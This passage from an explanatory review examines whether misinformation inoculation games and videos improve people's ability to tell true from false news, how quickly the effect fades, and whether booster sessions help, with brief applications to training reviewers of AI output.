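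In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested this in a preregistered study of 150 Indian participants, using the same headlines. About half saw the two sets of headlines in the original order, and the rest saw them in reverse. Overall, participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones did not change significantly (the area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it), and neither did their suspicion.

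The improvement did not replicate, but the order of the headlines does not seem to be the reason. If the later headlines had been easier, the 74 people who saw them in the original order should have improved too, and a group of that size would normally be large enough to reveal an effect of 0.45. They did not improve and only became slightly more suspicious. The results may differ because Seabrooke and colleagues recruited participants through an online research platform, or because the headlines had become harder or easier to judge with age. The original result could also have been a fluke, since the test had only two true headlines before the game and two after it. The new study had the same weakness and no control group.

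Seabrooke and colleagues also list other recent ROC results. In a 2022 sample of 1,216 online players, suspicion rose by d = 0.37 and discrimination by only 0.02. Among 516 Swedish pupils aged 16 to 19, the average area under the curve rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played *Bad News* in class. Seabrooke and colleagues dismiss this improvement as negligible because its effect size was 0.06. That effect size is hard to reconcile with the increase in area, which is slightly larger than in the 2019 online sample, where d was 0.17. The Swedish study had no control group, so it is weak evidence that the game works, but it shouldn't be counted as a failure.

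### Why practice with tricks might not sharpen judgement

If the critics are right, 15 minutes of learning about manipulation leaves people no better at recognising it in the news. Seabrooke and colleagues offer several explanations. Players get little practice with true news (see the previous section), and the manipulation techniques they learn may be poor clues that a story is false. For example, reputable newspapers have also published highly polarised coverage.

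Another possibility is that people already do fairly well without explicit rules, so learning them adds little. In an experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues describe, participants did better than chance even though they said they were guessing or using intuition for most headlines. Practice with examples might improve this unspoken knowledge more than rules do. Such practice markedly improved people's ability to tell AI-generated images from real ones, but a short course of it with news headlines did not help, as the previous section described.

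The argument about poor clues seems the most important for AI work, because a prediction follows from it. Teaching someone a sign of error should help them in proportion to how much more often that sign appears in faulty items than in sound ones. If the sign is equally common in both, the lesson can only change how often people flag items.

### The reply from inoculation researchers

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, used the critics' own method to reanalyse 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos consistently improved participants' ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news. Response bias did not increase, so participants did not become more suspicious or more trusting of news overall.

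This directly contradicts the critics on both points and rests on far more data than the reanalysis of five papers. Stafford, who set out the dispute for general readers, notes that the data and code are open and that the researchers registered their plan beforehand. In the researchers' plot, the curve for inoculated participants lies entirely above the one for control participants, as it should if inoculation makes people better at telling true from false.

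Stafford's one reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group, so they may share a flaw that more experiments of the same kind would not remove. The most obvious place to look for one is the test items. If the researchers define misinformation by clear but unrealistic signs and choose their fake posts to match, participants could learn to recognise such posts without getting any better at judging what they see online. On this view, 33 similar studies should not count for 33 times as much as one contrary study from elsewhere.

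That is a fair warning about how far the result generalises, because researchers wrote most of the fake posts in the *Bad News* experiments themselves and matched each one to a technique in the game. But it doesn't explain why one of the two reanalyses of this group's data found an improvement in discrimination and the other did not. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no clear gain, even though the five papers they used came from the same network and had fake posts of exactly this kind.

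The amount of data is a more likely reason. An analysis of 37,025 people can detect an improvement too small to show up in several groups of about 50 to 100 people. The early experiments found small advantages over Tetris, as one would expect if the true effect were positive but slight. Even an effect that is consistent across many experiments may make little difference to how many errors a person catches.

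The treatments differ too, because the critics covered only *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. This may also explain why earlier reviews disagreed. Lu and colleagues (2023) found in a meta-analysis of games and other formats that inoculation improved discernment. Seabrooke and colleagues looked at the studies included in both that meta-analysis and the critics' reanalysis. In those studies, inoculation mostly lowered the credibility of real news, as the critics had found.

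### Pooled analyses from other researchers

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint by a separate group, pools data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. It compares inoculation with other treatments, such as media-literacy training and payment for correct answers. Its conclusion is closer to that of the critics: inoculation made people more likely to judge information false but did not help them tell true from false.

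According to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*, inoculation changed d' by 0.002 compared with no treatment (95% interval −0.127 to 0.144) and shifted the threshold by 0.104 toward suspicion (95% interval 0.008 to 0.212). For the untrained reviewer in the earlier example, that shift would raise the hit rate from 60% to about 64% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to about 23%.

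These estimates are less decisive than one might expect from a total of 30,530 participants, because only 729 people in the main analysis had received inoculation. If the true gain in d' were at the top of the interval, the reviewer's chance of picking out the faulty item from a pair would rise from 78% to 81%. That benefit would be small but perhaps worth having, and this analysis can't exclude it. Inoculation may improve discrimination a little, as Simchon and colleagues found, and this analysis may have had too few inoculated people to detect it.

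The researchers also had to convert ratings into judgements of true or false. On a scale with an odd number of points, such as 1 to 7, the middle rating fits neither category, so they treated it as missing and excluded the participants affected. When they repeated the analysis using only experiments with an even number of points, no inoculated participants remained. The inoculation result therefore comes entirely from experiments in which middle ratings had to be discarded, and people who choose the middle may well be the ones who are unsure.

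Paying people for correct answers had the clearest benefit, raising d' by 0.199 without making them more suspicious. Payment doesn't teach a new technique, so some of the errors in these tests probably come from a lack of effort rather than a lack of skill. An employer who wants better checking might therefore get more from giving reviewers time and a reason to be careful than from a short game.

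Another independent analysis, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), is under way. The plan, registered in December 2024, is to reanalyse individual participants' data from many experiments and estimate the effects on discrimination and response bias separately. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (June 2025), Pfänder and Altay presented interim results from 13 experiments and concluded that it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people discriminate or only make them more sceptical. The experiments tested media-literacy lessons, warning labels and similar measures, but no inoculation games. No final results appear to have come out since, so the project can't yet be used to settle the disagreement.

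Their earlier work does show why extra suspicion is a drawback. It pooled 303 results from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the 303 cases, usually by a wide margin. But in 203 cases, they made more errors about true news than about false news, so most people already lean slightly towards disbelief before any training. They also see far more true news than false in everyday life, so even a small increase in suspicion could make them reject more true stories than it helps them catch false ones.

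### How much can the design of the studies explain?

The choice of test posts is probably the main reason the results conflict. Results in the early studies changed with the difficulty of the true posts, and the same thing happened within the 2021 *Go Viral!* experiment. Participants took another test a week later with new posts, and discrimination improved among both those who had played *Go Viral!* and those who had played Tetris. Tetris doesn't teach people to spot misinformation, so the new posts must have been easier. A test with two or three true posts is therefore a poor way to look for a small training effect, because a few posts can produce an apparent improvement even in a group that had no training.

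Test scores also depend on which posts use manipulation techniques. Players who have learned to recognize these techniques do better when only the fake posts use them, but raise false alarms when true posts use them too.

People become a little more suspicious when they rate posts a second time, whatever they did in between. In the Canadian experiments, this happened to the Tetris players too. Studies that only compare players before and after the game, without a control group, will therefore exaggerate how much suspicion it causes. But the critics found the same pattern in randomised experiments, so a lack of control groups can't be the main source of the disagreement.

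Tetris is also not an ideal comparison, because its players see none of the fake headlines that *Bad News* players spend 15 minutes with. Seabrooke and colleagues would prefer a control game with the same material, points and badges but no training. That would show whether teaching the techniques has any effect beyond that of seeing a lot of fake news.

The wording of the question seems to matter little as long as it concerns truth. Graham and colleagues asked about truth or accuracy where the original study had asked about reliability, and they found the same drop for fake posts. They also cite an earlier finding of no significant difference between asking whether a headline is accurate, reliable or trustworthy. Asking whether a post is manipulative measures something different, because some true posts are manipulative and some false ones aren't. *Bad Vaxx* players became better at naming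 manipulation techniques but not significantly better at judging whether headlines were true. A pooled analysis that includes many questions about manipulation could therefore show an improvement that questions about truth alone would not. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Go Viral!* players rated how manipulative posts were and showed no better discrimination immediately after the game.

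The two sides may disagree less about discrimination than their conclusions suggest. A small average improvement, larger when the test items resemble the lesson, would fit most of the evidence. The Canadian experiments fit least well because they found no improvement, but they could have missed a very small one.

The findings on suspicion are harder to reconcile. Suspicion rose in the reanalysis of the early studies, the Canadian experiments and the separate pooled analysis, but Simchon and colleagues found no increase across a much larger set of experiments. This may be because the treatments have changed. Most of the critics' evidence concerns early versions of two games that gave players almost no practice with true posts, and the designers have since added feedback exercises that raise trust in real news. Videos, which Simchon and colleagues included and the critics did not, may also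 cause less suspicion than pretending to be a fake news producer for 15 minutes. No one has compared the treatments directly, so both explanations are guesses. A similar course for reviewers that uses only faulty examples will probably lead them to reject some sound work.

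## How quickly does the protection fade?

Most of the tests described so far were given within minutes of training, but reviewers need training that still works months later. The fullest evidence on how long inoculation lasts comes from Maertens and colleagues, who ran five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people in the United States. They compared trained and untrained people immediately after the training and at delays of up to about a month. Some participants also received a booster, but results from those who didn't get one show how fast the effect fades.

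### Text, game and video over a month

The text experiment used the message that prepares readers for the claim that climate scientists disagree about global warming. A control group sorted words instead. Just before their test, all participants saw a misleading petition making that claim, then estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%). Among control participants tested on the first day, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among participants who had just read the inoculation text, the average rose from 85% to 92%.

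In the game experiment, participants played *Bad News* and then rated the reliability of posts that used manipulation techniques. The score was based only on misleading posts, so an improvement could reflect either better judgement or greater suspicion of all posts.

The main video experiment used a 30-second film on emotional language. Maertens and colleagues wrote a manipulative and a neutral version of each of ten news stories and showed each participant one version of each, chosen at random. The score was the difference between a participant's ratings of the manipulative and neutral posts, so someone who became more suspicious of every post would not improve their score.

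The table shows the effects without a booster. A positive d means that trained people did better than the control group. The Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour an effect over no effect.

| Training | Time of test | d | 95% interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Immediately | 0.74 | 0.58 to 0.90 | over 1 million |
| Text | 8 days | 0.38 | 0.21 to 0.56 | 878 |
| Text | 29 days | 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.47 | 2.1 |
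| *Bad News* | Immediately | 0.78 | 0.54 to 1.02 | over 1 million |
| *Bad News* | 9 days | 0.24 | −0.01 to 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Immediately | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.36 | over 1 million |
| Video | 29 days | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.37 | 26 |

The text lost about half of its effect in 8 days, faster than in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, where its effect did not decay significantly in a week. *Bad News* lost about two thirds of its effect in 9 days and had no significant effect at 29 days. The video started with a much smaller effect but kept 78% of it for a month.

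Many participants dropped out. In the text experiment, 24% of those due for the ten-day test and 48% of those due for the thirty-day test did not complete it. After all exclusions, 1,825 of the 2,657 people recruited remained, or about 260 per group. The *Bad News* experiment lost 33% and 47% at the same points and ended with 674 of 1,350 people, or about 135 per group instead of the planned 220. In the video experiment, 5,703 people provided usable answers on the first day, but only 2,220 completed all three sessions on time.

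Dropout rates differed by less than ten percentage points between groups, so dropout did not obviously favour the trained participants. But people who come back to a survey after a month are probably more conscientious than those who don't, and may remember more of what they learned. If so, these figures underestimate how quickly the average person loses the benefit. The video's 78% is also partly a comparison between different people, because the immediate estimate includes thousands who never returned.

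### Why "not significant" does not mean "gone"

The 9-day result for *Bad News* just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061). A gap of that size would not be very surprising if the game had no remaining effect. But the confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.50, so the data are also compatible with a medium-sized benefit.

The experiment was too small to settle the matter. If the true effect after 9 days were exactly the 0.24 that Maertens and colleagues observed, an experiment of this size would find a significant result a little less than half the time, judging by the width of their interval.

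A Bayes factor is more informative here because it can also provide evidence for no effect. It is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. A value of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if the training still works, and a value of 0.1 means they are ten times as likely if it no longer does. Researchers usually treat values between about one third and 3 as too weak to support either conclusion.

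The Bayes factor for *Bad News* at 9 days was 0.71, so the data were only 1.4 times as likely if the game had no effect as if it had one. At 29 days, Maertens and colleagues tested for any difference among the control group, the players without a booster and the players with one. The Bayes factor was 0.37, so the data were 2.7 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. They rightly call both results inconclusive.

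The text's effect at 29 days is also somewhat uncertain. It was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but its Bayes factor was only 2.1. The two measures can differ because a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers thought possible beforehand. Maertens and colleagues allowed for very large effects, which lowers the Bayes factor for a small one. Their interpretation didn't change much when they repeated the analyses with narrower assumptions.

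These results don't establish that the text's effect lasts longer than the game's. The text's effect was still significant after about nine days and the game's was not, but the two estimates, 0.38 and 0.24, differ by only 0.14. Combining their margins of error gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −0.17 to 0.45, so the text may have no advantage. The experiments also measured different things, so even a clear difference in d would be hard to interpret.

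According to the *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees objected that an earlier draft had described non-significant results as "mixed evidence", and the researchers removed the phrase. The referee also called the analyses well-powered, meaning the samples were large enough to detect the expected effects. That is hard to accept for *Bad News* because so many people dropped out.

Another referee thought it unfair to call thirty days "long-term" or to compare the method with vaccines, some of which last for decades. The researchers kept the word in their title, replying that memory research uses "long-term" for anything beyond a few seconds. But they added a warning that psychological inoculation generally protects less well than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner. The referee's standard is more useful for someone who checks work all year.

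### Does the video work for two weeks or a month?

Maertens and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about how long the video's protection lasts. In the abstract, they write that text and video inoculation can remain effective for a month, but in the discussion they write that the effects of the game and the video lost significance within two weeks.

The one-month result comes from the last of three experiments with videos, in which everyone took the rating test immediately after the first video and again about 29 days later. Nobody took a test in between, so the two-week result must come from the earlier experiments. One had 2,219 people and compared the 30-second video with a version lasting 1 minute 48 seconds. Each participant took only one test, either immediately or two weeks later. The other had 4,821 people and used the short video, with follow-up tests after 4, 10 and 30 days.

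The immediate test in the last experiment probably helped people retain the lesson. Maertens and colleagues list such quizzing as a booster and cite the difference between these video experiments as evidence. The 78% therefore applies to a video followed by practice on ten posts. The two-week result is a better guide for someone who watches the video without being tested afterward, although here too the loss of significance doesn't mean there was no effect. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026) examines how a brief video holds up in a real social media feed, on Instagram.

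This also makes it unfair to rank the video above the game. Earlier work had shown that repeated tests prolong the effect of *Bad News*, so the researchers tested each group of players only once after the game. The video group had an extra round of practice.

### The shape of the forgetting curve

The text experiment is the best one for working out how the rate of loss changes, because it has three estimates and each trained participant took only one test after the training. The simplest assumption is that the effect shrinks by the same percentage every day:

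d(t) = d(0) × e^(−kt)

Here t is the number of days since the training and k is the rate of loss. The effect fell from 0.739 to 0.384 in 8 days, so k is ln(0.739 / 0.384) / 8, or about 0.082 per day. The half-life, the time to lose half the effect, is ln(2) / 0.082, or about 8.5 days. If this rate had continued, the effect would have been only 0.07 by day 29.

The observed effect was four times as large, at 0.28. Between day 8 and day 29, it shrank at a rate that corresponds to a half-life of about 47 days, so the loss seems to slow with time. A curve with this property is

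d(t) = d(0) × (1 + t)^(−b)

With b = 0.30, it also passes through the first two estimates, and it predicts the third well.

| Day | Observed d | Constant rate of loss | Slowing rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 29 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

This is only an illustration based on group averages. The three estimates come from different people, so they don't show how any one person's memory changed over time, and their margins of error are wide. An effect that started at 0.65 and halved about every 22 days would fall within all three intervals in the earlier table. The slowing curve fits better, but the data don't rule out a constant rate of decay.

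The choice of curve matters a lot over longer periods. After five months, the slowing curve would leave an effect of about 0.17, while the constant rate, with a half-life of 8.5 days, would leave practically nothing. Neither figure is a forecast, because no measurement in these experiments goes past about the first month.

Either way, most of the loss comes early, whereas McGuire thought that protection against new arguments grows at first. Maertens and colleagues think his idea may have survived because few large studies had traced the decay. But the text experiment is not a fair test of his idea, since the petition made the same claim that the text had refuted. The experiment also had no test between the first day and day 8, so it could have missed a brief rise.

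### Is the game worse, or is its lesson broader?

If the protection from *Bad News* does fade faster than the protection from the text, the reason may be that players have more to remember. The text prepares people for one claim and the test then presents that same claim, so they need to remember little more than that nearly all climate scientists agree and that a petition suggesting otherwise is misleading. Players of *Bad News* have to remember six techniques and recognise them in posts on subjects the game may never have mentioned.

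Maertens and colleagues favour this explanation. They suggest that a specific message may be easier to remember and the matching misinformation easier to recognise. They cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation against particular content had larger effects than inoculation against techniques.

But the experiments can't show whether breadth is the cause, because the treatments differ in many ways. The text is short and passive and covers one claim, while the game is long and active and covers six techniques. The video is passive, like the text, but teaches a technique, as the game does. Each treatment also had its own outcome measure, and participants in the video experiment came from a different survey panel.

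The evidence that holds breadth more nearly constant points the other way. In the comparison of *Go Viral!* with infographics mentioned earlier, both treatments taught techniques, and the game's effect lasted longer. Stephan Lewandowsky's remark that the effects were "nearly the same" across formats, which the University of Oxford (2025) published with the new results, also fits poorly with the abstract's claim that the effects of games fade faster. To separate the two explanations, researchers could teach one technique or six, by text or by game, and give everyone the same test at the same delays.

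Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, ran a separate experiment on how quickly the effect of a different game, *Bad Vaxx*, fades. They used the "good" version, which teaches four techniques, and added a short feedback exercise. They tested each participant once, on a randomly chosen day up to 30 days later. Without a booster, the effect on participants' ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones was d = 0.76 in the first ten days, 0.28 from day 11 to 20 and 0.31 from day 21 to 30.

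The experiment doesn't show that the protection faded, let alone how fast, even though the estimates look like a steep drop followed by a plateau, as with the text. A constant effect of 0.3 would fit the intervals for all three periods: 0.04 to 1.47 for the first ten days, then −0.01 to 0.56 and −0.30 to 0.93. The final sample had 3,805 people in five groups, but the comparison for the first ten days appears to rest on only about 46 of them.

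### Longer training that lasted for months

Some training games on subjects other than misinformation have had much longer-lasting effects. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested games and videos designed to reduce common errors of judgement among intelligence analysts. These errors include confirmation bias (looking for evidence that fits what one already believes) and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure one considers).

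In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and cleared her of a crime, making judgements along the way that tended to bring out the biases. After each of three levels, experts explained the biases, and players learned how biased their own decisions had been and practised on new problems. The second game covered three other biases and gave extra practice to players who made mistakes. Each game took about an hour. The videos lasted about half an hour and explained the same biases with examples and advice, but without feedback.

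Participants took a bias test before the training, immediately after it, and again 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. About 240 people completed each laboratory session, and about 80% of them completed the final test. The table shows how far biased answers fell below their starting level.

| Training | Final test | Reduction immediately | Reduction at final test | d immediately | d at final test |
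|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 8 weeks | 46% | 35% | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| First video | 8 weeks | 19% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Second game | 12 weeks | 32% | 24% | 1.74 | 1.16 |
| Second video | 12 weeks | 26% | 19% | 1.75 | 1.07 |

Both debiasing games kept about three quarters of their reduction in bias for two or three months, while *Bad News* lost most of its measured effect in nine days. Each debiasing game covered three biases, so training on several topics doesn't necessarily fade within weeks.

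However, the comparison favors the debiasing games. Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions repeatedly. Using different questions each time kept people from remembering answers but not from getting used to the format. Everyone also took a test immediately after the training, which may have worked as a booster, as an immediate test seems to have done with the inoculation video. Morewedge and colleagues calculated d by comparing the same people before and after training, so it is not comparable with the figures for *Bad News*.

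The lack of an untrained group matters less for comparing the games with the videos, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other and both groups took the same tests. The first game reduced bias more than its video did, both immediately and after 8 weeks. The second game's advantage was smaller and no longer quite statistically significant after 12 weeks. Sellier and colleagues (2019), who later tested one of the games with business students, attribute the large effects to personalised feedback and practice. That is plausible, but the games also took twice as long as the videos and taught additional rules of logic and statistics, which could also explain their advantage.

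The first game apparently did more than help players recognise familiar puzzles, because they also improved on problems it had not taught. The test covered six forms of confirmation bias, but the game taught only three. Immediately after playing, players had improved about equally on the taught forms (d = 0.78) and the untaught ones (d = 0.79). Eight weeks later, the improvements were 0.24 on the taught forms and 0.65 on the untaught ones, but this difference was not significant after adjusting for starting scores.

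Morewedge and colleagues separately tested whether people could recognise and name the biases in written examples. In the first experiment, the video group's average score rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, then fell to 51 after 8 weeks. The game group's score rose from 36 to 59, then fell to 48. Players lost nearly half of their gain in naming biases, but only a quarter of their improvement in avoiding them. The video group was initially better at naming biases than the game group, yet its own answers were more biased.

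Reviewers, too, may forget the name of an AI failure type but keep the habit of looking up references, or remember the whole list of types without bothering to check. An employer who wants to know in June whether a January course still works should therefore give reviewers a mix of faulty and sound work to check, rather than a quiz on the list.

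## Do booster sessions restore the protection, and why?

A booster is worth giving only if it protects people better than a single session alone. Maertens and colleagues gave some participants in their text, game and main video experiments a second session eight or nine days after the first. These participants took their final test about 29 days after the first session, roughly three weeks after the booster.

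To tell whether a booster helps, researchers need to compare people who had one with people who trained only once. A comparison with untrained people shows only whether any protection remains after a month, and a single session can also leave some protection.

### One session or two

The text booster repeated the original message exactly. For the game, the researchers and DROG made a five-minute version of *Bad News*, in which players chose three techniques to revise and used them in a new chapter. The video experiment had three boosters. The first was the original video again. The second, the threat video, used emotional music and warned about manipulative content without explaining how manipulation works. The third, the memory video, explained emotional language again but left out the music and the warning.

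The table gives effect sizes (d) at about 29 days. For the videos, the fourth column comes from subtracting the third from the second.

| Booster | Boosted vs untrained | Trained once vs untrained | Boosted vs trained once | Memory of the lesson, boosted vs trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, repeated | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Short second game | not significant | not significant | not significant | 0.54 |
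| Video, repeated | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Threat video | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Memory video | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

People who had read the text twice estimated the scientific consensus on climate change about 9 percentage points higher than untrained people did, and people who had read it once estimated it about 5 points higher. The second reading's advantage of about 4 points could be due to chance. It was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.085), and the data were 1.5 times as likely if the second reading made no difference as if it did. But each group had only about 230 people, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.19 standard deviations requires more than 400 per group.

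Even if the advantage is real, it may come partly from having read the text more recently. The boosted group last read it 21 days before the test, compared with 29 days for the group that read it once. The effects of a single reading at 8 and 29 days suggest that an effect of about 0.3 would remain after 21 days. The boosted group's effect was 0.48, but the difference is within the margin of error. None of the three experiments included a group that first read the text on the day of the booster, which would have shown whether two readings work better than one recent one.

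The short second game helped players remember the lesson but had no detectable effect on how they rated misleading posts. With about 110 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Players also reviewed only three of the six techniques, and they may have picked the ones they already knew best.

The memory video is the only booster with good evidence of an advantage over a single session. That advantage was 0.21, with a margin of error from roughly 0.08 to 0.34, estimated from the published intervals. After a month, its effect was larger than the 0.30 effect of the original video on the first day. Showing the original video again added almost nothing, although it contains much the same explanation.

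In the *Bad Vaxx* experiment, Maertens and colleagues had some participants play the whole game again after about ten days. From day 11 to day 20, the effect compared with no training was 0.43 for those who had played twice and 0.28 for those who had played once. From day 21 to day 30, the figures were 1.13 and 0.31. Only those who had played twice did significantly better than untrained people, which the researchers describe as a boost that lasts at least four weeks. But the difference between playing twice and playing once was not significant in either period.

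The figure of 1.13 is also too high to be believable, since it would mean that protection more than doubled while people had time to forget. Only about 125 people, spread over five groups, took the test in that period. Judging by the wide interval around the figure (0.34 to 1.93), probably fewer than ten of them had played the game twice.

### The memory-motivation model

The boosters also help test why protection fades. Maertens combined the two explanations, forgetting and lost motivation, into a memory-motivation model in a doctoral thesis, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2022). The 2025 experiments tested that model.

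According to the model, a first session gives people a lesson to remember and makes them feel that they could be misled, which motivates them to resist. That motivation helps them remember the lesson, presumably because they pay more attention to it. They later resist misleading posts mainly by remembering what they learned, so their protection shrinks as they forget. A booster restores protection by strengthening the memory.

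The model therefore keeps McGuire's idea of threat but gives it a smaller role in making protection last. In his signed referee report in the *Peer Review File*, the inoculation researcher John Banas pointed out that Pfau and colleagues had already proposed in 2005 that memory adds to the effect of threat. The first draft had presented the 2005 paper as an argument against threat, and the researchers corrected this.

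In the text and video experiments, Maertens and colleagues measured memory with 12 factual questions about the lesson. These covered, for example, the topic of the messages and the video's example of emotional language in a headline, which changed a "serious" accident to a "horrific" one. They used a similar test for the game. To measure motivation, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with three statements, for example that thinking about misinformation motivates them to resist it.

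The memory test was less consistent than the motivation measure. Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when answers to the questions on a scale are more closely correlated, was between 0.57 and 0.66 for memory and between 0.81 and 0.90 for motivation. A noisy measure usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so memory may matter more than these experiments suggest. But the memory questions test whether people recall details of the lesson, not whether they can use it.

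One referee asked for evidence that the scales were valid and asked whether the researchers had piloted them. The researchers added the alpha figures, which show consistency but not validity, and their reply did not mention any pilot data. The referee also noted that the preregistration had not defined the motivation measure, although the survey contained several candidates. That could let researchers choose whichever gives the best result. The researchers replied that they knew of only one published measure of this kind of motivation and that the others were exploratory.

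### Why the threat video is a weak test of motivation

None of the boosters left people measurably more motivated at the final test than a single session did. In the text experiment, the data were about 45 times as likely if the untrained, once-trained and boosted groups were equally motivated as if their motivation differed. In the game experiment, they were about 29 times as likely. So the boosters probably did not work by keeping people more motivated.

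The threat video was meant to raise motivation, but three weeks later people who had seen it were no more motivated than people who had trained once (d = 0.02). It may have raised motivation for a few days, when nobody was measuring it. Participants may also have had little room to become more motivated, because the average motivation score was already 4.85 out of 7. The experiment shows that this video did not help, but it can't show whether a lasting increase in motivation would.

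Banas doubted that the threat video could have worked, because it warned people but gave them nothing to think through. The researchers agreed and added the point to their paper.

### Is memory the cause?

Maertens and colleagues also used a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of training into the part that runs through another variable, here memory, and the part that does not. In its simplest form, it estimates two equations:

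memory = a × training + other influences

protection = c′ × training + b × memory + other influences

Training is coded as 1 for trained people and 0 for untrained people. The part of its effect on discernment that runs through memory is a × b, where a is how much training raises the memory score and b is the increase in discernment score associated with each extra memory point. The rest of the effect is c′. If a were 2 and b were 0.1, memory would account for 0.2 points of the improvement in discernment. The researchers' models add motivation as a second route and let it affect memory.

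In the text and video experiments, the analysis linked inoculation to protection through both memory and motivation. In the game experiment, motivation was linked to protection only through memory. Across all formats, memory was the best predictor of how well people resisted misinformation.

Random assignment lets the researchers conclude that training raised memory scores, but not that better memory caused the protection. The estimate of b compares people who remembered the lesson well with people who remembered less of it, and these groups may differ in other ways. For example, careful readers probably remember more of a video and also judge posts better, so memory could predict protection without causing it. In the text and game experiments, participants also answered the memory questions and took the misinformation test in the same session, so the timing doesn't help establish whether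 memory or protection came first.

In the video experiment, training had no detectable direct effect once the analysis accounted for memory and motivation, a result called "full mediation". The model predicts this, but the same problem with careful readers remains.

Boosters give better evidence because they were randomly assigned. If memory protects people, a booster that improves memory more should also protect them more. The memory video fits this prediction, since it improved both memory and discernment. But the repeated video improved memory slightly more (0.33 against 0.27) and hardly improved discernment.

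One possible explanation is that seeing the same video twice helps people recall its details, while a new explanation helps them recognise the technique in unfamiliar posts. The difference between the two videos could also be partly due to chance, since it comes from a single experiment. Remembering the lesson probably matters, but scores on questions about it seem to be a poor guide to which booster works best.

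The memory video also only helped people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. The researchers clarified their wording after one referee warned against confusing this with detecting misinformation.

### When the test is a booster

People may also get a booster by accident when researchers test them. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments in which participants played *Bad News* or Tetris and rated the reliability of headlines. In the first, researchers tested 151 people at regular intervals, and the effect of *Bad News* on ratings of fake news stayed stable for at least three months. The follow-up tests came after 1, 5 and 13 weeks and used the same headlines, according to 1cademy's study notes, *Design of Experiment 1 Testing Longitudinal Effects of Inoculation Interventions*. In the second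 experiment, 194 people went without the regular tests, and the effect shrank over two months and was no longer significant.

Participants in the first experiment might have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. A third experiment, with 170 people, found that neither this nor the mix of fake and real headlines explained the lasting effect.

These experiments suggest that regular tests preserve the effect, but the evidence is an indirect comparison of two small experiments with different participants and follow-up periods. One found a significant effect and the other did not, which does not prove that the effects differ. It is also unclear what the tests preserved. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed two of the 2021 experiments, they found that players had become more suspicious but barely any better at telling true from false, so regular testing may have kept people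 suspicious for three months.

*Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without an early test in the same experiment. The first study, with 503 people, used a video. Some participants rated social media posts right after the video and again 48 hours later, while others rated posts only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, people who had taken the immediate test were still better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42), but those who had not taken it were no better (d = 0.01). The second study, with 673 people, used a game and gave very similar results. It also found evidence that the immediate test had strengthened memory of the lesson.

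This is the clearest evidence that a test can work as a booster. Capewell and colleagues also conclude that lasting effects require active practice, but in the 2025 text experiment the text still had an effect of 0.38 after 8 days, even though trained participants took no test before the final one. Practice may matter more when people have to apply a technique to new examples than when they only have to recognise a single claim.

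Psychologists have found in many other settings that recalling something strengthens memory more than studying it again, which they call the testing effect. Leder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a stronger effect when people received feedback after recalling the material. Someone who rates ten posts after watching a video on emotional language has to recall the technique and look for it in each post, as they will have to do in a later test.

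Repeated testing makes long studies difficult to interpret. A control group that takes the same tests lets researchers subtract the effect of getting used to the questions, but not the effect of practising the lesson, because untrained people have no lesson to practise. The difference between the groups then reflects both the training and the practice, so the effect of the training seems to last longer than it would have without the practice.

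Testing each trained person only once, as in the 2025 game experiment, avoids this problem, but it requires many more participants and can't show how quickly each person forgets. The control group still took the test at all three delays. Maertens and colleagues thought this acceptable because earlier studies had found that repeated tests had little effect on control groups. But people tend to become slightly more suspicious when they rate posts again. If that lowered the control group's ratings of misleading posts, the game and its booster would look less effective than they were.

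Everyone in the main video experiment had already practised on the first day's test, so the repeated video and the threat video may have had little protection left to restore. A booster might do more for people who had watched a video without taking a test, but that experiment can't show how much more.

Everyone who played the game in the *Bad Vaxx* experiment did its feedback exercise and then wrote a short message to help others avoid being misled, which required them to recall what they had learned. The comparison between one game and two therefore again involved people who had all had some practice.

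### How many boosters, how far apart and of what kind?

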